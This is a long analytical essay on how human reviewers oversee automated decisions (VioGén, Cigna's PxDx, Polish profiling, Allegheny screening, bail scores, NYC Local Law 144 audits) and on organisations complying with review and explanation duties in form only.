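Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how the police must protect the woman. The measures range from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

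Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), conducted without access to the system's data, reports that officers did not change the system's calculated risk level in 95% of cases. The figure comes from a study that AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* dates to 2014, so it predates the current form and rules.

Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation, but in doing so it treats a figure about 95% of cases as if it were about 95% of officers, which is a much stronger claim. Polish data show how the two can differ. Counsellors there left more than 99% of profiles unchanged, but only about half had never changed one. The Spanish figure is also compatible with good review. If the software underestimated the danger in 5% of cases or fewer, officers could in principle have caught all of them.

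Officers could not have corrected any overestimates, because they may raise the risk level but not lower it. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which set out the rules in force since 30 June 2025, keeps this restriction. The restriction makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is far worse than protecting one who is safe. It also leaves officers plenty of room to raise levels, since in 2021 about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest of the five levels then in use.

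An officer may raise the risk level because of signs of danger that the form's questions do not cover. This is close to what review should involve, because the officer adds facts that the score does not include. The officer also knows the answers on the form, having entered them, but does not know the formula. A psychologist who had long been in charge of VioGén declined to tell AlgorithmWatch exactly what it was.

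Raising a woman's risk level creates work for police, because the protective measures for each level are compulsory and a woman at medium risk must be reassessed within 30 days, compared with 60 or 90 days at low risk. A unit without enough staff for the measures must tell its superiors. These rules might discourage some officers from raising a level, although that is an inference. Eticas cites research in which officers relied more on the automated result when the pandemic increased their workload. It had no data on whether women were less well protected as a result.

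The woman herself may be able to help correct the assessment. The 2025 rules require police to tell her the risk level and the most important indicators in her case. If she hears that the form records no threats with a weapon, she can say if there was one. Before the reform, victims interviewed for The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) rarely knew that an algorithm was involved in their cases.

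The same newspaper reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit. Without such data, nobody outside the ministry can check whether officers raised the right scores. The newspaper's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced an overhaul in January 2025, after officials faced questions about how well VioGén worked. The system is still in use, and official figures for May 2026 (*Datos estadísticos*, 2026) sort cases into the reform's four new levels: low, medium, high and extreme.

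### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

Review times can sometimes prove that reviewers did not properly examine cases, which an override rate cannot. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims for tests and treatments. Cigna's PxDx software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which the company considered the procedure appropriate. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went into a batch for one of Cigna's doctors to reject.

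According to Cigna records that ProPublica examined, the company's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They did not open the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told the reporters.

At that speed, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors may have examined a few claims properly and barely looked at the rest, but even if they spent no time on the rest, they could have given five minutes to at most one claim in 250.

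Cigna disputed the report. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for speeding up payments, and that the tool did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. That is fair as far as care is concerned, but patients may still have to pay the bill, and Cigna's point doesn't establish whether a doctor made the decision. Patients could appeal, but ProPublica found that Cigna had expected only about 5% of them to do so.

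Patients filed a class action in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans said a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the patients argue, among other things, that a doctor who signs off a batch has not decided anything. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed. At that stage the judge had to consider whether the claims were legally plausible, and did not determine what the doctors had done.

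### Why agreeing is easier

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends cases for immigration officials to act on. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported on documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to those documents, officials must explain their decision in writing only when they reject a recommendation. The Home Office replied that officials review every recommendation on its merits.

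Both statements could be true. The documents describe a procedure, but without an override rate or review times they cannot show how officials behave under it. Still, one answer clearly takes less effort than the other under this procedure, and the same is true of the other systems.

| System | What it takes to agree | What it takes to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Confirm the profile | Type a justification that the ministry can inspect |
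| VioGén | Keep the calculated level | Identify further signs of danger, then provide more protection; lowering the level is impossible |
| Cigna's PxDx | Sign off a batch | Examine a claim individually |
| Home Office tool | Accept without an explanation | Explain the rejection in writing |
| Allegheny County's child welfare tool, highest scores | Open an investigation | Get a supervisor's approval |

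A supervisor can use a justification to check for favouritism, and developers can learn from it where the system goes wrong. But when an interview lasts about five minutes, a justification that takes another five doubles the time for that case. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska identify the written justification as one reason Polish counsellors so rarely changed a profile, because it took time and the ministry could check it afterwards. The software also displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes.

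AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. A counsellor who accepts a bad profile can blame the software, but one who replaces it with another bad profile is personally responsible for the mistake. So even a counsellor who thinks a change is slightly more likely to be right than wrong may decide that it isn't worth the risk.

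Official guidance can also lead reviewers to look for the wrong kind of mistake. Polish training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude did not match their answers. The ministry worried that unemployed people would lie to get services they were not entitled to. Counsellors who followed this advice would have looked for dishonest applicants, and might have paid much less attention to honest ones whom the formula had misjudged.

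Quotas and performance targets have a similar effect. In April 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who said her managers had pressed her to work faster. Cigna measured how quickly its doctors handled cases, and she was slow because she checked them thoroughly. She said some of her colleagues kept up by copying denial wording that a nurse had already prepared. Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews.

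Day's account comes from one person, and Cigna contests it. It is still useful because nurses, not an algorithm, made the recommendations she reviewed. If she is right, time pressure leads to rubber-stamping even when reviewers can read a colleague's reasons and call that colleague to discuss them.

A deeper conflict exists between what organisations want from these systems and what they ask of reviewers. Green explains that governments adopt algorithms partly to limit individual officials' discretion and make decisions more consistent. The Polish ministry wanted standardised decisions but also gave counsellors the final say. A manager who bought the software for consistency may see an override as a failure to use it properly.

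*How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that affect how well frontline staff can oversee a system. Automation bias is a cognitive limit, while the written justifications, caseloads and warnings are part of the circumstances.

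### What a better explanation would not change

None of these causes is a lack of explanation. Cigna's PxDx system used a simple rule, rejecting a claim when the diagnosis was not on the list for that procedure. A doctor could understand this rule completely and still not know whether the patient needed the test. To find out, the doctor had to open the patient's file, which takes longer than 1.2 seconds.

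The Polish formula was more complicated, but it still only added up points for answers, most of which the counsellor had just entered. An explanation could usefully have shown the counsellor that a particular answer had pushed someone into the third profile, but it would not have shortened the queue outside the office or made the written justification less risky.

A reviewer's lack of access to the underlying facts is easily confused with the lack of an explanation. The lender's reviewer may know exactly how many points the loan applicant lost for the missed payment and still need her bank statements to find the mistake. The mistake will probably also go uncorrected if the reviewer has the statements but no time to read them, or expects a reprimand for every override.

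We can often distinguish these causes by asking what the reviewer would do with a perfect explanation. If the reviewer would do nothing with it, the organisation has to change something else first. But a reviewer with enough time, authority and evidence may still need an explanation to know which fact to check.

### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

The strongest evidence that real reviewers can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Call screeners there take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

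For a time, a technical fault gave the software wrong values for some of its inputs, so the screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated what the scores should have been and compared the screeners' decisions with both versions. They report that screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

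This is rare evidence from practice that reviewers override wrong outputs more readily than right ones, even when no one tells them which are wrong. It is better evidence than a raw override rate because the researchers could establish which scores the software had miscalculated. However, a wrong score does not always lead to a wrong decision, since a family might need an investigation whether its score is 12 or 15. The finding therefore doesn't give us a value for c in the formula.

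The screeners also had advantages that the lender's reviewer may lack. They heard the caller's account and could consult the county's records about the family, so they had a good deal of information that did not depend on the score. Such information helps to check the score's inputs, and the fault affected those inputs. The screeners might have found it much harder to notice a formula that gave correct inputs the wrong weights.

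A later interview study in Allegheny by Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) supports this explanation. Screeners said they relied on case details that the model could not take into account, and on their own sense of what it did well and badly. They also described organisational pressure over how they used the score. Another reason for disagreement was that the score predicts a removal that may happen long after the call, whereas screeners worry about whether the child is safe now. Some of their overrides were therefore judgements about immediate safety rather than corrections of the model's prediction.

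In the same year, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of the screeners' decisions. The gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9%, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers measured it. The screeners attributed the smaller gap to looking at the whole situation and allowing for the algorithm's limitations. A smaller gap could also come from missing danger to Black children or investigating white families needlessly, so it is not necessarily fairer.

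Reviewers in Poland and screeners in Allegheny both had to justify some of their overrides to someone above them, but the Allegheny screeners had more information about each case and more professional responsibility for it. The two systems differ in so many other ways that we cannot tell how much each factor contributed to the contrast.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

American judges have more freedom than most other reviewers. In many places they see a score estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and they can disregard it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that this could improve decisions because a judge may know things that the data do not contain, such as whether the defendant has expressed remorse. But a judge may also be tired or react to irrelevant impressions, such as the defendant's demeanour.

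The scores leave room for improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six scoring tools used before trial, in which a standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one defendant who goes on to reoffend and one who does not, a tool with a value of 0.64 gives the first a higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Laws that encourage judges to use the scores have had limited success. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial, and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson found that the law increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that Kentucky's judges departed from the recommended default more often for Black defendants than for white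 defendants with similar scores. The judges' discretion therefore added a disparity, unlike that of the Allegheny screeners, which reduced one.

A judge can also have good reasons to depart from an accurate score. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where the score treated youth as a strong sign that somebody would reoffend. Judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences anyway, because they considered them less to blame. A judge could do this without doubting the prediction, so a researcher would be wrong to count every such departure as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants.

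The most informative study of judges' overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which examines bail decisions. The researchers faced the same problem as lenders, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. They used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that defendants are assigned to them more or less at random. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have detained, so the lenient judge's cases help show how such people behave.

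They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. These judges resemble the uninformed reviewer in the earlier arithmetic.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The researchers found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events. Although all of the judges had the authority to disagree and none had to click through a batch in 1.2 seconds, most could not tell which scores to change.

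## How organisations meet review and explanation duties in form only

In symbolic compliance, an organisation adopts the visible forms that a law asks for without producing the effect that legislators wanted. Cigna could truthfully have told a regulator that doctors had signed off the 300,000 claims it rejected in two months, and the Polish employment ministry could have pointed to a counsellor's confirmation on almost every profile. An inspector who checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong. Symbolic compliance does not require bad faith, since a manager who appoints a reviewer, writes a procedure and files the training records may sincerely believe that the organisation has done its duty.

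### How employers came to define compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory by studying how employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define it. According to *Organizations and Law*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's summary of her 1992 article, employers had to work out for themselves what discrimination meant and how to measure their compliance.

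Employers responded to new civil rights laws with visible measures such as equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written disciplinary rules. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced the spread of such procedures through 52 organisations. She concluded that the laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, even though none explicitly required any particular procedure.

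These structures can have little to do with what happens at work. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes employers who open an equal opportunity office but give its staff no real authority, and managers who use a disciplinary policy to cover up discrimination. Employers' lawyers still advise their clients that such structures will protect them, and later argue the same in court. Judges begin to infer from the existence of a grievance procedure that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether the procedure works. By then, the employers' idea of compliance has become the legal standard. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the content of the law comes from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

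In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and three colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges deferred to employers' structures more and more often. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power, or when the case depended on something the judge could not observe, such as the employer's motives. It is just as hard for a judge to observe whether a reviewer really thought about a file. The Amsterdam District Court faced that problem with Uber's fraud team, and accepted the company's description of its procedure.

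Krieger and colleagues also found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a structure, such as a grievance procedure, without examining it. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The evidence that deference increased is stronger than the evidence that it affected who won, since a judge who already favours the employer may cite its grievance procedure merely to justify the result.

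### Whether symbolic structures can gain substance

A review procedure set up only for show might later become effective. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. A token reviewer, for example, could become a real one. A lender might appoint her to satisfy its lawyers, but after a year she could have seen hundreds of complaints, know which credit bureau makes the most mistakes, and be able to cite the company's own policy when a manager tells her to hurry.

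Krieger and colleagues discuss earlier research that suggests when organisations are likely to comply in form only. Employers increased the number of women and minority managers when they had concrete goals and somebody held them accountable for the results, for example through agreements with the government that set targets and timetables. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little and may have harmed minority groups.

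If the same is true of human review, the reviewer's post will become more than a formality where someone outside the department counts the mistakes she corrects. Time alone is less likely to have that effect. The comparison is imperfect because an employer can count its women managers, but a lender doesn't know how many of its refusals were wrong.

### From workplaces to privacy departments

Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, extended Edelman's theory to privacy law, which now contains most rights to review and explanation. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives of companies that sell compliance software, as well as product demonstrations and industry literature. Vague requirements, such as the duty to design products with privacy in mind, let compliance staff decide what the law means. They often interpret it as a risk to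 the company, so they aim to avoid lawsuits and investigations rather than to protect customers.

Waldman also argues that clear rules can have the same result if they concern procedure. For example, the GDPR sets a clear one-month deadline for answering a request. Software can record that the lender replied to the loan applicant on day 29, and the file will look complete even if the reply did not answer her question.

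Many of the people who produce this paperwork want to protect customers. A Jotwell review of Waldman's later book describes well-meaning, well-trained privacy staff whose employers limit their influence and use their work for other ends. It is therefore hard to judge a company by the quality of the people it hires.

Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes a critic who rejects Waldman's conclusion that privacy assessments aren't working. Waldman's interviews show how people in the industry understand their jobs, but they cannot measure what companies would have done without the assessments, including how much harm was avoided because an assessment stopped a product before launch.

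### Why a lender might add a nominal reviewer

Under the GDPR, a lender has a financial reason to put someone's signature on each refusal. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people a year and pays an employee €40 an hour to approve each refusal in five seconds. The work takes about 1.4 hours and costs €56, whereas informed review of the 50 contested refusals in the earlier example cost about €670. If everyone accepts the signature as a human decision, the lender also avoids the duty to review and, on the Amsterdam appeal court's reading, the duty to explain.

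The courts' test of meaningful involvement should prevent this, but only if somebody investigates. If a fine would be €500,000, roughly what Hamburg's authority imposed in 2025, the pretence saves money as long as the annual chance of a fine is below about one in 800. These figures are invented and exclude bad publicity and the cost of writing explanations. They suggest that a modest risk of inspection could change the lender's calculation, and that a strict legal test might not if nobody inspects.

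Laws that also cover decisions in which a human took part, such as the Consumer Credit Directive, remove this incentive. Loosening the restriction on automation would also weaken the incentive, because a lender that may lawfully refuse people automatically has less need to pretend that a human decided. The lender would still have to offer a review afterwards, but that review could also exist in form only. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* warns that the European Commission's proposed changes to Article 22 could make automation the default for jobs, credit and services, and reduce human intervention to a formality.

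### Standard text as an explanation

If nobody tests whether explanations are useful, a duty to explain also tempts organisations to comply in form only. Nannini (2024), in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reviews the academic debate and finds a recurring conflict between people who want to contest decisions and companies that want to disclose little to protect trade secrets. A cautious lender might write to every rejected applicant: "We considered your income, existing commitments and payment history. On this occasion, you did not meet our criteria." Both sentences are true, but an applicant rejected because a payment was wrongly recorded as missed could not discover the error from them. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an EU lender owes more than this to an applicant who asks for an explanation, but it might keep sending the letter until somebody complains.

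American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and cannot say only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But they can use a model form with tick-boxes, so here too a letter can comply in form without explaining much. An applicant learns that something is wrong if the lender ticks the box for delinquent credit obligations, but not if it ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", although the lender could argue that a higher income would have got her the loan. An auditor who only counted the letters with a ticked box would rate the two explanations as equally good.

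Researchers can also request explanations and read the replies. In a 2022 study, Jacob Dexe and colleagues recruited insurance customers in five European countries, who asked 26 companies how they had set the customers' premiums. The replies contained omissions and other shortcomings. This method shows what customers receive, but not why an insurer gives no details. The insurer may be avoiding its duty, or it may correctly believe that the premium was not a solely automated decision.

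### Signs that distinguish form from substance

An inspector with access to a lender's records could look for signs that the required documents do not reveal.

| In the file | What could still be missing | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's signature on every refusal | Any examination of the case | Time spent on each case; record of the documents opened |
| Policy that lets reviewers override the system | Freedom to use it | Overrides by each reviewer, and how managers responded |
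| Explanation letter for every refusal | Facts about the applicant | Whether people refused for different reasons get different letters |
| Appeal procedure | A realistic chance of success | Share of appeals that succeed, especially those with new evidence |

None of these signs is conclusive. An employee can open a bank statement without reading it, and a simple case may take only a few seconds. If every rejected applicant gets the same letter, the lender might have only one rule. Organisations can also fake signs of real review once they know what inspectors look for. For instance, a lender could disable the "confirm" button for the first minute, which would raise its average review time without anyone reading more.

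The signs are more useful in combination. A reviewer who takes four seconds, never opens a document and has never changed a result is very unlikely to be catching mistakes, while one who takes ten minutes and calls the credit bureau when an applicant disputes an entry at least has a chance to.

### How the reviewer gets the blame

The nominal reviewer can also help the organisation by taking the blame when a bad decision becomes public. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the person nearest to a failing system, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the blamed person similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

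One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light indicated only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators made serious mistakes while relying on a misleading indicator that somebody else had designed.

Something similar could happen at the lender, where the written procedure requires reviewers to consider each file carefully but their workload leaves them five seconds per case. If a newspaper discovers that the lender has refused hundreds of people because of false records, the lender can point out that an employee approved each refusal without following the procedure. A more thorough written procedure makes the employee look worse. Detroit's police chief did much the same when he blamed investigators for the arrest that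 followed a false facial recognition match.

Reviewers can therefore be blamed either for changing an automated decision or for accepting it. The Polish counsellors feared trouble if they changed a profile, but after a scandal the public might have asked why they accepted so many bad ones.

In *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, Guillaud (2026) recounts an experience the researcher Antonio Aloisi had at an airport. An airline's algorithm had sold too many tickets. The staff at the gate were there to help sort out the problem, but they could only follow the procedure. They gave the last two seats to the first two people on the waiting list, without considering anyone's circumstances.

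Aloisi thinks regulators like human oversight partly because it is easy to audit. An inspector can check whether a responsible person is present much more easily than establish that a system does not discriminate. But organisations often give that person the responsibility without the information, training or authority they need. Guillaud qualifies this criticism with a point from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, that an attendant who can let people through is a reasonable safeguard for a simple system such as an automatic gate.

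Reviewers bear less legal blame than the crumple zone metaphor implies. The GDPR holds the deciding organisation responsible, and the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, not its employees. Reviewers are more exposed to disciplinary action and bad publicity. The metaphor also doesn't fit reviewers who deserve criticism, such as an employee who has an hour, the bank statements and the power to reverse a refusal, but never opens the file.

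### Counting published audits in New York

The most detailed counts of compliance concern New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission a yearly independent audit of how each tool treats people of different sexes and races, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The law does not require employers to explain individual decisions, and they must offer human review only if another law requires it. The law is useful here because anyone can check whether an employer has published the documents.

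For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for them in autumn 2023. The students had up to 30 minutes to search the website and job listings of each employer in a random sample of 391, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates.

| Employers | Number | Published a bias audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
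| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both, but the researchers explain why it doesn't follow that 95% of employers broke the law. If the students found no audit, the employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding an audit because the results look bad. It may also have complied out of the students' view, by sending notices only to applicants or putting the documents on an obscure page. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that should and don't.

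Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Of two employers using identical software, one could therefore be exempt because its recruiters say they give the score and the interview equal weight. The law thus creates the same incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer as the GDPR, although it does more to avoid doing so. Several employers published statements that they did not use such tools or did not rely on them "solely", although avoiding sole reliance is not enough to escape the law.

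The published audits may also be unrepresentative. American regulators treat an "impact ratio" below 0.8 as a warning sign, meaning that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fail this test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer in New York had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so low ratios don't violate it, but publishing them could help someone sue under federal discrimination law. An employer's lawyers might reasonably think it less risky not to publish the audit.

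### What the published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits in 44 reports. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

Many of these audits could satisfy the law and still reveal little about the tool. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool scores people. Employers may also pool their data with other companies' data, so readers often could not tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that published it. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants.

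In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. The researchers worked out how much this could change a group's selection rate. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x).

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. The sex of another 40 applicants is unknown. If all 40 are women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 140 women, or 32%, and the ratio falls to 0.64. If it selected them all instead, the ratio rises to 1.21. The published 0.9 is therefore compatible with either serious discrimination against women or an advantage for them.

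By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that everyone whose details are missing belongs to the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that these people resembled the other applicants in sex and race, the share fell to 28%. Even without adjusting for missing details, 53% of audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with Wright and colleagues' much lower figure, because each audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if only one of them is low.

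Some employers had not even met the formal requirements. The law requires them to disclose when they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date in 86% of the audits. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. New audits sometimes replaced old ones at the same web address, so an applicant who wanted to know how a tool had performed when it rejected her might no longer be able to find the evidence.

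### When the regulator checks only the form

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of this enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17. If the department's single finding was among those 17, it had caught at most 6% of the problems.

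This fits the last step of Edelman's theory, in which authorities accept visible structures as compliance, but it could also have a simpler cause, such as too few staff with the technical knowledge to evaluate an audit. The department also relied heavily on complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study, which is unsurprising because applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

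Enforcement may improve. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits, so it would benefit from the stricter enforcement they advise employers to prepare for. The city has a similar problem with its own software. A separate state audit criticised it for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

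### Europe's coordinated action on recruitment in 2027

European data protection authorities can demand an employer's internal records, unlike students checking its careers page. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) announced that its next coordinated enforcement action will cover automated decisions in recruitment. Participating national authorities will examine how employers that use automated screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Authorities can decide whether to take part in the weeks after the announcement, and the action will start during 2027.

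Coordinated enforcement actions end in a published report. The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, a notice about the previous year's choice of topic, lists earlier actions on cloud services, data protection officers and the right of access. Participation is voluntary, so the results may not represent every country, and an employer may notice no difference if its country's authority does not take part.

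The EDPB has not announced how the authorities will investigate. If they send questionnaires, many employers will probably answer that software only supports their recruiters, as employers told the British regulator. The authorities would learn more from records of which applications recruiters opened, because these would show how many candidates nobody looked at.

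## Tested and proposed ways to make review effective

Records of which files a recruiter opened can reveal that the recruiter never looked, but they don't help a recruiter who looks and still misses the mistake. Researchers have tested a few ways to help such reviewers, mainly by changing what they see and when they see it. Most other remedies, including new rights for affected people and new duties for organisations, are still proposals.

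### Deciding before seeing the output

If reviewers agree with the system out of habit, an organisation can make them record their own decision before they see the system's output. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgements and makes people think. Other versions make people wait for the recommendation or request it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

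In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people, comparing ordinary AI explanations with three designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's recommendation. The forcing designs reduced the acceptance of wrong recommendations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off between better decisions and frustrated users. At work, a reviewer who resents having to answer before seeing the system's answer can enter a careless one and then copy the system's.

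Later results are mixed. In one-off decisions, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, according to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But the summary also cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. An organisation should therefore test forcing functions on its own cases before relying on them.

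It is also harder to have the reviewer decide before seeing the software's result when handling complaints, because he knows that the software refused everyone in the queue. The lender could mix in some approved applications, which would mean reading more files. The reviewer would still gain no new facts, and he might trust a false record more once he learns that the software reached the same result.

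Training has similar limits. In research cited by the EDPS, people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards, but Green cites studies showing that training cannot eliminate the bias.

### Showing reviewers the source documents

A reviewer can check a recommendation faster if it comes with the passages that support it. The best test of this approach is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a July 2026 study of debt collection cases in Los Angeles. Defendants there respond to only 6% of such cases, so the court's own check is often their only protection. Its staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for a judgment, although the files average 55 pages. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, but the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as an expired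 deadline for suing.

The researchers built an assistant that goes through the legal requirements one by one. A language model extracts relevant passages, software confirms that they appear in the file, and the model then writes a recommendation that cites them. The reviewer can open the cited page and see the passage highlighted.

In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly gave some of them the assistant. On average across the requirements, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time.

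| Type of defect (number in the trial) | Defective requests caught, without → with assistant | Sound requests wrongly faulted, without → with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment (11) | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% |
| Should reduce the amount (18) | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% |
| Creditor should amend the papers (44) | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% |

The assistant generally helped students catch more defects while raising fewer false alarms. But the numbers are small. In the first row, students with the assistant caught nine defective requests instead of eight. Because such defects were rare, they still wrongly faulted about 17 sound requests on these grounds.

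Students caught most of the assistant's wrong suggestions, but on several requirements they accepted wrong suggestions where students working alone had judged correctly. They gained more from following correct suggestions than they lost by following wrong ones.

No group in the trial saw recommendations without citations, so the trial cannot show how much the citations contributed. The students also had more time than court staff and a checklist, which may have helped both groups. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the court itself.

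A lender could build a similar tool that shows the reviewer the bureau's entry next to the applicant's bank statement, but someone would first have to obtain the statement.

### Asking for reasons when reviewers agree

The Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, which made agreement the easier choice. An organisation could remove this imbalance by asking for reasons in both cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the techniques that have reduced over-reliance, but this is a brief summary of earlier research, not a test on working reviewers. The EDPS's training advice, by contrast, mentions explanations only for outputs that the reviewer rejects.

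The reviewer's reason should refer to something outside the score. "The score is below 600" only repeats the output, whereas "the bank statement for March shows no payment" shows that the reviewer opened a document. Similarly, California's SB 947 will require reviewers to corroborate an output before an employer acts on it.

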